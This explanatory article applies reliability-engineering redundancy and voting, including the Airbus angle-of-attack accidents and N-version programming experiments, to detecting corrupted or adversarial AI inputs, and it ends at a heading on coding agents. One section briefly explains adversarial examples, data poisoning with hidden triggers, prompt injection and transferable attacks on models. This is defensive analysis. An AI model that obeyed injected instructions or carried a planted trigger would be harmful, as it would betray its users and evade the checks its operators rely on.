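# Can AI systems detect corrupted or adversarial inputs the way redundant engineering systems do?

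## How redundant systems notice a bad signal

Engineers build redundancy into a system by duplicating important parts, so that the system keeps working, or at least fails safely, when one copy goes wrong. An airliner carries several sensors for the same quantity, and the operators of an electricity grid take more measurements than they need to work out the state of their lines. The extra measurements serve as backups, but they also let a computer check for errors by comparing them. Because the measurements should agree, one that differs from the rest is a sign of trouble even when nobody knows the correct value.

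AI systems act on a great deal of data that strangers can alter. An image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, may receive a photograph that someone has retouched to fool it. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, may learn from text that anyone could post and answer from web pages that anyone can edit. "Corrupted input" is input that is wrong, whether by accident or on purpose. "Adversarial input" is input that someone has made wrong to change what the system does. Comparing copies might catch either accidental or deliberate errors, but how often it does depends mostly on what the copies have in common. Reliability engineers were working on that question long before anyone asked it about AI.

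### Detecting a fault and masking it

A channel is one of several parallel paths that answer the same question. It can be a sensor, a program, a model, a document or one of several answers from the same model. The voter compares the channels' outputs and then chooses, averages or rejects them.

Sailors had a rule to go to sea with one chronometer or three, but never two. When two clocks disagree, the navigator has detected a fault but can't tell which clock is wrong. With three clocks, one of them wrong, the navigator can go by the two that agree and sail on, which engineers call masking the fault. If the outputs are numbers, the voter can take the middle one. With one bad channel out of three, the middle value is either a good reading or lies between two good readings, no matter how far off the bad one is.

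Detecting a bad signal is enough when the system can do something safe without the correct answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two such systems. On the Airbus A310, two programs on separate microprocessors controlled the slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that give a wing more lift at low speed. The system compared their outputs continuously and disconnected itself if they differed by more than a set threshold for longer than a set delay. Backup procedures let the crew fly on and land without it. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways ran two programs for points and signals. Any difference between their results turned the signals red, which was safe because it stopped the trains. An aircraft that needs a working computer to stay in the air cannot safely shut that computer down, so its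 designers need at least three channels and a voter that can keep the system running when one channel disagrees.

The threshold must be set carefully because two correct programs can do the same calculation in a different order and get slightly different decimals. Knight and Leveson report that such differences had made correct programs look faulty in an earlier experiment. A tight threshold causes false alarms, while a loose one lets small errors through. Someone who knows the threshold can also deliberately keep an error just below it, whereas an accidental fault would stay below it only by chance.

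An attacker can also exploit a safe response. Someone who controls one of the two Gothenburg programs can turn every signal red, even though they cannot turn one green by themselves.

### What a vote is worth if failures are independent

Suppose that each of three channels is wrong with probability p, and that the failures are independent, meaning that knowing one channel has failed says nothing about whether another has. A two-out-of-three vote goes wrong when at least two channels fail. There are three ways to pick the pair that fails while the remaining channel works, each with probability p²(1 − p), and all three fail together with probability p³. So the vote fails with probability

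3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

For p = 0.01 this comes to 0.000298, or about 3 in 10,000, roughly 34 times lower than the failure rate of a single channel. The figure slightly overstates the risk because it counts every case with two wrong channels as a failure. If the two are wrong in different ways, there is no majority, and the voter could at least detect that. This can't happen on a yes-or-no question, where two wrong channels always agree.

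Voting helps only if p, the probability that a single channel is wrong, is below one half. At p = 0.5, three independent channels do exactly as well as one. At p = 0.6, the vote is wrong about 65% of the time, compared with 60% for a single channel.

The voter can fail too. If it fails once in a thousand times, the whole system fails at least that often, so redundancy can no longer cut the failure rate from 1 in 100 to 3 in 10,000. Hardware designers usually accept a single voter because a circuit that takes a majority of three is far simpler than the computers it compares. That reasoning doesn't apply when the voter in an AI system is itself a language model, because it is no simpler than the channels and can read the same doctored text.

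### Shared causes

Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. The p² in the formula did not apply because it assumes that channels fail independently. In a common-mode failure like this one, several channels fail together from one cause, so comparing them either shows nothing wrong or favours the wrong answer. The second outcome is worse because the voter then rejects the one channel that works, as has happened with angle-of-attack sensors on Airbus aircraft. Software can also have common-mode failures. In Knight and Leveson's own experiment, programs that people had written separately failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

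In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of university lecture slides, Rausand and Lundteigen split a shared cause into a root cause, which is the thing that goes wrong, and a coupling factor, which is the property that exposes several channels to it. In one of their examples, two pressure sensors read from the same tap on a pipe. Solids block the tap, and neither sensor registers the high pressure. The blockage is the root cause, and the 

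shared tap is the coupling factor. Their list of coupling factors includes the same design, hardware, software, maintenance staff, procedures, environment and location. Better components reduce failures of every sort, while separation and diversity specifically reduce the coupling.

The usual way to put a number on this is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It divides a channel's failures into an independent part and a part that comes from shared causes, and calls the shared fraction β. Whenever a shared cause strikes, the model takes every channel to fail. The failure probability of a two-out-of-three vote is then close to

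βp + 3[(1 − β)p]² − 2[(1 − β)p]³.

Suppose one tenth of each channel's failures come from a shared cause, and each channel's failure probability p is still 0.01. The shared term is 0.001 and the independent terms add about 0.00024, so the vote fails with probability of about 0.0012. That makes the vote about 8 times less likely to fail than a single channel, down from about 34 times without the shared cause. Shared causes now account for four fifths of the system's failures.

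Buying more channels hardly helps, because the term βp does not depend on how many there are. The gain can never exceed 1/β. The same arithmetic for other values, always with p = 0.01:

| Share of failures from a shared cause (β) | Two-out-of-three vote fails | Gain over one channel | Three-out-of-five vote fails | Gain over one channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00030 | 34 | 0.00001 | about 1,000 |
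| 0.01 | 0.00039 | 26 | 0.00011 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 0.00124 | 8 | 0.00101 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.00315 | 3.2 | 0.00300 | 3.3 |

IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, has a checklist of 37 questions for estimating β. It yields values between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the valves and other devices that carry out the system's decisions, and between 0.5% and 5% for the logic in between. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints about the checklist, including that its scores look arbitrary and come without explanation. The model itself is also crude, because it doesn't allow for a shared cause that takes out two channels of five and spares the rest. Later models do, but β remains a common benchmark. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) compares repair policies under 31 models of component failure, all set to the same beta factor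 between pairs of components.

### How many independent voters a committee amounts to

With larger groups of channels it is often easier to measure how strongly their errors go together than to sort failures by cause. Let each of N votes have variance v, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of the average vote is then v[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N. If the votes were independent, N_eff of them would have an average with variance v/N_eff. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent voters:

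N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Fifteen voters with ρ = 0.3 count for 15/5.2, or about 2.9. However many more join, the number never passes 1/ρ, here about 3.3.

The formula comes from survey statistics, where people in the same household or village tend to give similar answers, and researchers now apply it to language models. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, explain why separate answers from one model are correlated even though no answer influences another. Some questions are hard for that model, and on those all its answers tend to be wrong. Different models are not safe from this either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports what its title announces about a panel of nine language models from seven families. By the formula, that means an average correlation of roughly 0.4 between their errors. (This ρ and the β of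 the last section are nearly the same number when failures are rare and a shared cause strikes every channel, so the panel sits well outside the range that IEC 61508 gives for hardware.)

N_eff, the effective number of independent voters, measures how much the share of votes varies, not how often the majority is wrong. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives an example in which, with probability χ, all voters copy one common vote, and otherwise they vote independently. Any two voters have correlation χ, so N_eff stays below 1/χ. But when they vote independently, the majority keeps getting more accurate as the group grows, however large it already is.

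N_eff can also be misleading in the other direction. If three channels with p = 0.01 in the same setup copy a tenth of the time, N_eff falls only from 3 to 2.5, but the majority's error rate more than quadruples, from 0.0003 to about 0.0013.

The reliability of a large committee's majority vote depends on whether there are situations in which a typical member is more likely to be wrong than right. Let S stand for everything the voters have in common and p(S) for the chance that one voter is right, given S. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that as the committee grows, the probability that the majority is wrong tends to the probability that p(S) is below one half. Correlation that never pushes p(S) below one half only slows the fall in error as the committee grows.

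Committees with the same ρ can have very different error rates, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the voters in two committees are each right 80% of the time on average. In the first committee, they are right 90% of the time on half the questions and 70% on the other half. In the second, they are right 81.25% of the time on 64 questions out of 65 and always wrong on the remaining one. Both committees have a correlation of 0.0625, so N_eff cannot exceed 16 for either. If the first committee is large enough, it gets practically everything right, but the second still gets one question in 65 wrong however many voters are added.

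### Channels that give arbitrary answers

A broken part can also send different values to different neighbours, which is worse than giving them all the same wrong answer. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) illustrate this in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* with generals who surround a city and communicate by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, but some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors who may send anything to anyone. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be his.

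Three generals, a commander and two lieutenants, cannot guarantee agreement if one of them is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 reports receiving "retreat". Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders. Since the commander may be loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to attack. But if the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 did receive "retreat" and has to obey it for the same reason, so two loyal lieutenants do opposite things. Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two which order he received, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. In general, tolerating f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals. If fewer were enough, three generals could tolerate one traitor by each simulating a third of the larger group, which is impossible.

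The result assumes that every message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can tell when one is missing. If the generals can also sign their messages so that nobody can forge or alter them, a commander who signs two conflicting orders reveals himself as a traitor. With such signatures, the bound no longer applies, and the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are.

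In many systems, a trusted voter collects the channels' outputs, so the channels do not need to agree among themselves. Schneider (1990) explains in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* that such a system needs 2f + 1 channels to outvote f that behave arbitrarily, because f + 1 good ones remain. If failed channels always fall silent in a way that others can detect, f + 1 are enough. To survive a single failure, a designer therefore needs two channels if failures are always silent and detectable, three if they can be arbitrary but the voter is sound, and four if there is no trusted voter and no signatures.

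These counts hold however a bad channel behaves, provided that at most f channels are bad. Schneider explicitly assumes that each failure affects at most one processor. The counts also don't cover bad input. As Lamport and colleagues point out, a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and their method can then only ensure that every processor uses the same meaningless value. Their remedy is separate input devices, such as several radars as well as several computers in a missile defence system. Much of the trouble with AI systems also enters through the input. For example, five models that read the same false web page may agree perfectly.

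### When someone chooses the fault

Lamport and colleagues distinguish random malfunction from "malicious intelligence", which requires stronger signatures. To guard against random malfunction, a processor can sign a message by multiplying it by a secret number and keeping the remainder after division by some large number P. A broken processor would produce the right signature by chance about once in P tries. This method is far too weak against a person trying to forge the signature, so the designer has to use cryptography.

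Voting changes in the same way. The p = 0.01 in the formulas is a frequency over the inputs a system ordinarily receives, but an attacker does not draw inputs at random. If all three channels fail together on one input in a thousand, ordinary use produces such an input 0.1% of the time, while an attacker who has found one can use it every time. Security then depends on whether such an input exists and how hard it is to find, and neither can be determined by measuring p, β or ρ on ordinary data. In the made-up example, the attacker's job is to manufacture the 65th question. Redundancy may still make that job harder, because the attacker has to fool most of the channels with one input or compromise several sources instead of one.

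Attacks on AI systems come in a few standard forms.

An adversarial example is an input, often an image, that someone has changed slightly so that a model misreads it. The change can be too small for a person to notice. It works because the attacker tests which small changes move the model's output in the desired direction. Random changes of the same size would rarely fool the model.

Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in a model's training data. The resulting model may behave normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, so ordinary tests can miss the damage. Every model trained on the same data is exposed to the same harmful examples.

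In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that a language model reads as data, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. This works because the model receives its user's instructions and the outside material as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them.

An adaptive attack is designed to get around a particular defence by someone who knows how that defence works. Defences are often tested first against attacks that predate them, and the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, may be low. A low rate in these tests is weak evidence that the defence would stop an adaptive attack.

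An attack transfers when it is made against one model and also works on another. This lets an attacker develop an attack on a model they own and use it against one they cannot inspect. In a committee of models, transfer has the same effect as correlation between accidental errors. If it is high, one input can fool a majority of the models.

### What an AI system can duplicate

Designers of AI systems have at least five things they can duplicate, and each leaves something in common.

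| What is duplicated | Example | What the copies still share |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Several documents on one question | Authors who copy each other, or one attacker who plants several documents |
| Sensors | A camera and a LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses | The scene in front of them, and the software that combines their readings |
| Training sets | Several models, each with its own part of the data | The origin of the data and the method of training |
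| Models | Language models from different developers | Much of the public text they learned from, and the input they are given |
| Samples | Several answers from one model to one question | Everything except the random choices made while writing the answer |

The right-hand column lists coupling factors. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, name three that apply to groups of language models: overlapping training text, biases from the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, and a prompt that steers all the models towards the same starting point. The group can then repeat one unsupported line of reasoning and outvote the member that is right.

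Duplication can catch only problems that enter after the paths divide, so where they divide matters as much as how many there are. If a model has read one forged document, comparing ten samples of its output won't reveal the forgery, because they all rely on that document. With ten documents from separate publishers, the voter may detect that one doesn't fit with the rest.

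## Angle-of-attack sensors on two Airbus aircraft

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle at which its wings meet the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wings lose much of their lift, or stall. Airbus's flight control computers push the nose down when the angle gets close to a stall, even if the pilot is pulling it up. A false reading can therefore send an aircraft into a dive when it is flying safely, or leave it unprotected when it is about to stall.

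In late 2008, two Airbus aircraft with three angle-of-attack sensors each had accidents involving bad sensor readings. Nobody had tampered with either aircraft. On Qantas flight 72, the computers mishandled one bad reading out of three. On an XL Airways Germany aircraft registered D-AXLA, two sensors were wrong together and outvoted the one that worked.

### How the computers combined three readings

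Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008 with 303 passengers and 12 crew. *In-flight upset* (2011), the investigation report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes the computers' logic in detail. Sensor 1 was on the left side of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. Each sensor sent its readings to the computers through its own data unit, which also supplied airspeed, altitude and other quantities.

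For most quantities, the computers used the middle of the three values. Airbus avoided this for the angle of attack because sensors 2 and 3 could both go wrong in the same way, for example when the aircraft slipped sideways through the air. The computers instead averaged sensors 1 and 2, one from each side, and used sensor 3 only for comparison. An average offers no protection against a wild value, so Airbus added other rules:

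- The computers compared all three readings 25 times a second. If one differed from the middle value by more than a threshold for more than one second, they rejected its unit for the rest of the flight, without any message to the crew.
- As soon as sensor 1 or 2 crossed a threshold of this kind, the computers stopped using the live readings and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- In normal operation, the value they used could change only at a limited rate.

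After the 1.2 seconds, the computers used the current average of sensors 1 and 2. For that one sample, they did not limit the rate of change or check the readings against sensor 3. Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest time an aircraft could fly on an old value while manoeuvring, so the computers then had to use a new one.

These rules dealt with a sensor that jumped to a wrong value and stayed there, because the computers rejected its unit after one second and were averaging the two remaining sensors by the time the hold ended. The rules also dealt with a single short spike, which was over before the hold ended. They failed if a second spike was present when the hold ended.

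### Spikes 1.2 seconds apart

About three hours into the flight, unit 1 began sending out short bursts of wrong values, probably because its processor was attaching the value of one quantity to the label of another. The unit marked some of its other data as invalid, but not the angle of attack. Two minutes later the nose dropped. Airbus's simulations reproduced the recorded movement with this sequence:

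| Time since the first spike began | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | about 2.3° | about 2.3° | 2.3°, the average |
| 0 seconds | first spike | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| Under 1 second | back to normal | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6°, second spike | 2.3° | 26°, the new average |
| About 1.6 seconds | back to normal | 2.3° | falling gradually from 26° |

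Each spike lasted less than a second, so the computers never rejected the unit. The rate-of-change limit, which was meant to block sudden jumps, instead slowed the return to the correct value.

At 26°, the stall protection commanded 4° of nose-down elevator. Another mechanism, which counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed, added 6°. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's pull on the sidestick had no effect. The nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon, throwing almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. Less than three minutes later, a more complicated pattern of at least four spikes made the nose drop again, though less sharply.

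The other two units worked normally throughout, so the middle of the three readings would have stayed at about 2.3°. The computers therefore had enough information to mask the fault. They filtered out almost all of the many spikes on that flight, and failed only when they switched from the remembered value back to live readings.

The flight control computers were redundant too, but this did not prevent the second dive. Each primary computer had two channels that calculated the elevator position separately. The channels sampled the sensors at slightly different times, so they disagreed briefly about the spike. This disagreement made the system hand control from computer 1 to the others, although the fault was in the unit supplying computer 1 with data. The other computers applied the same rules to the same data, and computer 2 was in charge when the nose dropped again.

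### A flaw introduced by a repair

Airbus took the first version of the A330's rules from the smaller A320, which regulators certified in 1988. That version had no 1.2-second hold. On a test flight of the closely related A340 in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong at the same time, and the computers rejected the correct data from unit 1. Airbus rewrote the rules to handle this common-mode failure, but the new rules made the aircraft vulnerable to a single faulty unit.

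Airbus's safety assessment of the new rules concluded that a false angle of attack could force the nose down only if two units were wrong at the same time. Airbus used the unit manufacturers' failure analyses to estimate the probability of this at below one in a billion per flight hour. Its engineers had also considered spikes from a single unit and judged that the rules could handle them. They knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but in their experience there were very few on any one flight. The ATSB thinks they could probably have found the gap by systematically trying every type of input in each mode of operation, especially at the transitions between modes. Simulations and tests aimed at known faults would not realistically have included two spikes exactly that far apart.

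Within eight days of the accident, Airbus had instructed crews to switch off a unit that showed the same signs. It then redesigned the algorithm, which still averages sensors 1 and 2 but has no 1.2-second hold and checks more thoroughly that the three readings are consistent. The new algorithm also monitors each sensor for oscillation, so it can detect a spiking sensor from that sensor's own readings over time. If it finds a problem, it rejects the unit for the rest of the flight. The ATSB mentions other checks that would have prevented the flaw or reduced its effect, such as comparing the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch.

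### Two sensors frozen at almost the same angle

D-AXLA was an A320 that XL Airways Germany had leased from Air New Zealand. On 27 November 2008 it took off from Perpignan in southern France so that the crew could check its systems before returning it to its owner. According to *Information Sheet I* from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving while the aircraft was cruising at about 32,000 feet and stayed in the same positions until the end of the flight. All seven people aboard died when the aircraft crashed into the sea.

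Three days earlier, maintenance technicians had rinsed the aircraft without protecting the sensors. Water got into two of them and froze at altitude, according to AIN's *Accident A320 Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (2010), which summarizes the BEA's final report. Albright (2016), a case study that quotes the BEA's report, gives the frozen positions as 4.2° and 3.8°. Both angles were plausible in cruise, so neither reading looked wrong when the sensors froze.

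The flight control computers of the A320 family compare the three sensors' readings and reject one that differs from the other two. On D-AXLA they rejected the third sensor, the only one still moving with the airflow. Because sensors 1 and 2 reported a modest angle, the protection stayed inactive as the aircraft slowed towards a stall. The frozen sensors also made the minimum speeds on the pilots' displays incorrect.

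Although the vote had discarded the third sensor's correct reading, that sensor could still trigger the separate stall warning. *Blokkering av AOA sensors* (2018), a repost of the Aviation Safety Network's account, records that the warning sounded.

In the beta-factor model, failures caused by a bad rinse belong to the shared fraction. If the water had frozen in only one sensor, the other two would have outvoted it.

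### The crew's part

The aircraft flew on with frozen sensors until the pilots deliberately slowed it to check that the stall protection worked. The BEA attributed the accident mainly to the way they improvised the check, which left them too busy to notice that the sensors were frozen.

The crew had no training for check flights. Air traffic control had refused to let them fly the planned manoeuvres in general airspace, so they tried to fit the checks in where they could. The BEA found that they had to "adapt and improvise", as quoted by Flight Safety Foundation. They tested the stall protection at about 4,000 feet, on the approach to Perpignan. Airbus required the test to be done at about 14,000 feet and at a set speed, which for this aircraft was 123 knots, according to FlightGlobal. The pilots had a document listing the speeds but did not use it.

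That speed was effectively another channel, because an aircraft measures its airspeed without the angle-of-attack sensors. The pilots could have compared the measured airspeed with the listed figure and seen that the protection was late, and at 14,000 feet they would have had more room to recover.

When the stall warning sounded, the tail was still trimmed to hold the nose up. The computers then stopped adjusting the trim automatically, and the displays showed a message to use manual trim. The pilots did not use the trim wheel, which the BEA lists as one of the causes, as quoted in *Airbus crash/training flight*, a thread on a pilots' forum. The nose rose to 57° and the speed fell below 40 knots. The aircraft hit the water less than two minutes after the test began. The BEA thought other factors had probably contributed, including fatigue and poor coordination among the three pilots in the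 cockpit, according to BAAA, an archive of aircraft accidents.

### When the vote has too little information

A better voting rule could have prevented flight 72's dives, because two of its three channels were correct. On D-AXLA, the three readings at any one moment looked just as they would have if sensors 1 and 2 had been working and sensor 3 had failed, so no rule using only those readings could have distinguished the two situations. The final A330 rules had the same weakness, because if two readings were wrong by similar amounts, the computers would reject the correct one and average the other two.

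Detecting the fault required information from outside the vote, such as airspeed or the sensors' own past readings. A working vane moves as the aircraft slows, descends and turns, so the lack of any movement in these two was a sign of the fault.

*German Investigators Cast Wider Net For Frozen AOA Sensors In Pamplona Dive* (2015) reports that two sensors also froze on another A320-family aircraft. They stuck at about 19,500 feet during the climb and stayed frozen for more than 90 minutes. The computers kept using both because their values were similar. This time the sensors had stuck at an angle too high for the conditions that followed, so the protection intervened when it should not have and the aircraft dived. The manufacturer inspected the sensors and found no contamination, damage or defects that would explain the blockage.

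These two events cast doubt on estimates such as Airbus's one in a billion flight hours. That figure was for the A330 and A340, which have different equipment, but at such a rate two events would take two billion flight hours on average, far more than the whole A320 family had flown. An estimate based on failures of individual units can easily miss a cause that affects several sensors at once, such as a careless rinse.

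### What 28 million flight hours show

By the end of 2009, A330s and A340s had flown more than 28 million hours, and Flight 72 was the only flight on which false data from one unit had moved the elevators. The ATSB puts the rate of such events at less than 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. European certification guidance allowed a rate of up to 10⁻⁷ for a "hazardous" failure, one that may seriously injure or kill a few people but does not destroy the aircraft. An estimate based on one event is imprecise, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 10⁻⁹ to 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the true rate could have been somewhat above the limit.

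The voting logic handled ordinary faults very well over those hours, including the occasional spikes that Airbus knew about. It also coped when the unit from flight 72 first malfunctioned, in September 2006. The spikes caused false stall warnings for 30 minutes but had no reported effect on the flight path.

Another major reason for the low accident rate is that units rarely failed in this way. Investigators know of only three such episodes in 128 million hours of operation, including hours on other types of aircraft. One of the three caused the dives on flight 72. In the last, in December 2008, the crew followed Airbus's new instructions and switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds, leaving little time for another dive. Once a unit had started producing frequent spikes, the vote was much less dependable than the accident rate for all flight hours suggests.

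These rates apply only to chance faults. Someone feeding false readings to the computers could have timed two spikes 1.2 seconds apart on purpose, just as an attacker on a power grid can choose false measurements that agree with one another.

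## Programs written independently by people and by AI agents

When one flight control computer on Qantas flight 72 handed over to another, the second made the same mistake, because it applied the same rules to the same data. Copies of a program contain the same errors, so comparing their outputs can reveal a broken processor but not a bug. One remedy is to have several people write the program separately, then run every version on each input and use the output that most versions produce. Engineers call this N-version programming. It relies on people making different mistakes when they work separately.

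Until recently, a second version of a program took nearly as much work to write as the first. AI agents can now write dozens of versions from one specification, and researchers are again asking whether programs written independently also fail independently.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write a simple anti-missile program. The program reads up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane, checks them against 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set of tests so that the entry test would not filter out the same mistakes from every program.

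The experimenters then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. For each input, a program had to produce 241 true-or-false values. A single wrong value or a crash counted as a failure.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 127 inputs. The excess is 100.51 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence.

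Every common fault in the preliminary analysis appeared at both universities, so the students' shared surroundings do not explain these faults. In one case, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the programs compared numbers only to a limited precision. Because the cosine barely changes near 0 and 180 degrees, the programs could treat two different angles as equal. Knight and Leveson attributed this fault to a poor understanding of numerical analysis, not to the specification.

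Programs with the same mistake do not necessarily fail on the same inputs. The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight inputs. Conversely, some faults that made programs fail together looked unrelated and were in entirely different parts of the code. Counting the mistakes that programs share is therefore a poor way to predict the outcome of a vote.

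Voting still helped a great deal. On average, a single program failed on 702 of the million inputs. Calculated from the published counts, the average for a vote among three programs, across all 2,925 possible groups, was about 37 failures, or 19 times fewer. If the programs had failed independently, that average would have been about one. A vote among all 27 would never have been wrong, because no more than eight programs failed on the same input. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) caution in *Modelling software design diversity* that these are averages, and that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

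### What the critics said

The result annoyed supporters of N-version programming, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students. Nearly five years after the first publication, Knight and Leveson quoted and answered the objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics called the experiment a casual classroom exercise with too little testing. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The 200 tests were only an entry requirement, and the students had already done their own testing. Experience did not seem to prevent shared faults either, since one participant with more than ten years of professional programming made faults that coincided with those of a student who had none.

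The critics also pointed to a later UCLA experiment with flight control programs, which had found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA organisers had counted faults without testing whether the programs failed together. The experiment's 64-page specification also prescribed the algorithms in such detail that the designs were practically the same. A NASA group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, later ran the statistical test on programs developed in a similar way and also rejected independence.

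A third objection was that Knight and Leveson had counted a vote as failed even when the wrong programs disagreed with each other, which a voter can detect. They replied that the vote is meant to keep the system running, which it can't do without a majority. A recount with a separate vote on each of the 241 values gave identical results.

The critics had a stronger case when they questioned how far the experiment applies to other software, and the original paper had limited its conclusion to this one program. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, reports that later projects with stricter procedures produced fewer shared faults. Fewer shared faults did not always make voting more effective. In one flight control experiment, the average group of three failed about 13 times less often than a single program, but in the NASA experiment it failed only 4 times less often. Both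 gains are smaller than the one in Knight and Leveson's data.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why programs might fail together even if their authors never communicate. Imagine all the programs that people might write for a specification, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. Pick two programs at random. For that particular input, each fails with probability θ(x), and because the two were chosen separately, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that the system receives gives

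P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the value under independence. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is unlikely for any real task.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that half of all programs fail on each hard input, and that no program fails on the rest. A program chosen at random then fails 0.5% of the time. If failures were independent, two such programs would both fail 0.0025% of the time. Instead, they both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 0.25% of the time, which is 100 times as often. If one program fails, the input must be hard, so the chance that the other fails rises from 0.5% to 50%.

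In this example a vote of three is no better than one program, because on a hard input it is wrong half the time. That result depends on how many programs fail on the hard inputs. The next table keeps the hard inputs at 1% and changes that share:

| Share of programs that fail on a hard input | One program fails | Vote of three fails | Gain from voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.028% | 3.6 times |
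| 30% | 0.3% | 0.216% | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% | none |
| 60% | 0.6% | 0.648% | a loss |

In every row, two programs fail together exactly 100 times as often as they would if they were independent. So a large excess of joint failures is not enough to determine whether voting is worthwhile. Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting helps on average if no input makes more than half the programs fail. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the hardest inputs made eight of the 27 programs fail.

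Even then, the benefit can be far below what the independence formula predicts. Eckhardt and Lee describe a hypothetical case where no input makes more than a tenth of the programs fail. To bring the failure probability below one in a billion, a designer who assumed independent failures would use five versions, but seventeen are needed. In other hypothetical cases, adding versions helps at first and then makes the system less reliable.

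Bishop describes one way hard inputs arise. Many programs combine several conditions with "or", so the result is true if any of them is true. A mistake about one condition then affects the result only when all the others are false, which depends on the input and so happens for every version at once. If one input in ten exposes such mistakes, two programs whose internal errors are independent will still visibly fail together ten times as often as they would if their visible failures were independent. The anti-missile program has many "or" conditions, and Bishop thinks it may be close to a worst case in this respect.

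The independence assumption matters most for systems that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider three programs that run once a second and each fail once in a million runs. If their failures are independent, a majority vote among them fails with a probability of about one in 100 million per hour. Without that assumption, the probability could be anything from zero to about one in 100. Testing cannot determine the true figure at the reliability that aircraft need. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, ten copies would have to run for an average of about 114,000 years to produce one failure.

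### Making programs different on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programmers draw on the same range of methods, so that they all find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed each version to have its own method. If θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) are the shares of programs that fail on x under methods A and B, then

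P(both fail) = mean of θ_A × mean of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard under method A tend to be easy under method B, and the two programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the extreme case, no input is hard under both methods, and the programs never fail together.

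This has happened in practice, at least for individual faults. Bishop describes an experiment on software for shutting down a nuclear reactor, in which researchers could switch single faults on and off. A fault in one program only turned a correct 0 into a 1, while a fault in the corresponding part of another program only turned a correct 1 into a 0, so at least one of the two was always correct. Other pairs of faults in the same experiment caused failures together far more often than chance would predict.

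It is hard to know beforehand which differences between methods will matter. For two-out-of-three votes, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing methods without relying on conditions that nobody can check in practice. Manufacturers have come to different conclusions. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used deliberately different software in the A320 family's flight controls, whereas Boeing decided against it for the 777. Keeping the teams apart would have restricted conversations between software and systems engineers, and Boeing regarded those conversations as an important defence against errors in the requirements.

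### The experiment repeated with coding agents

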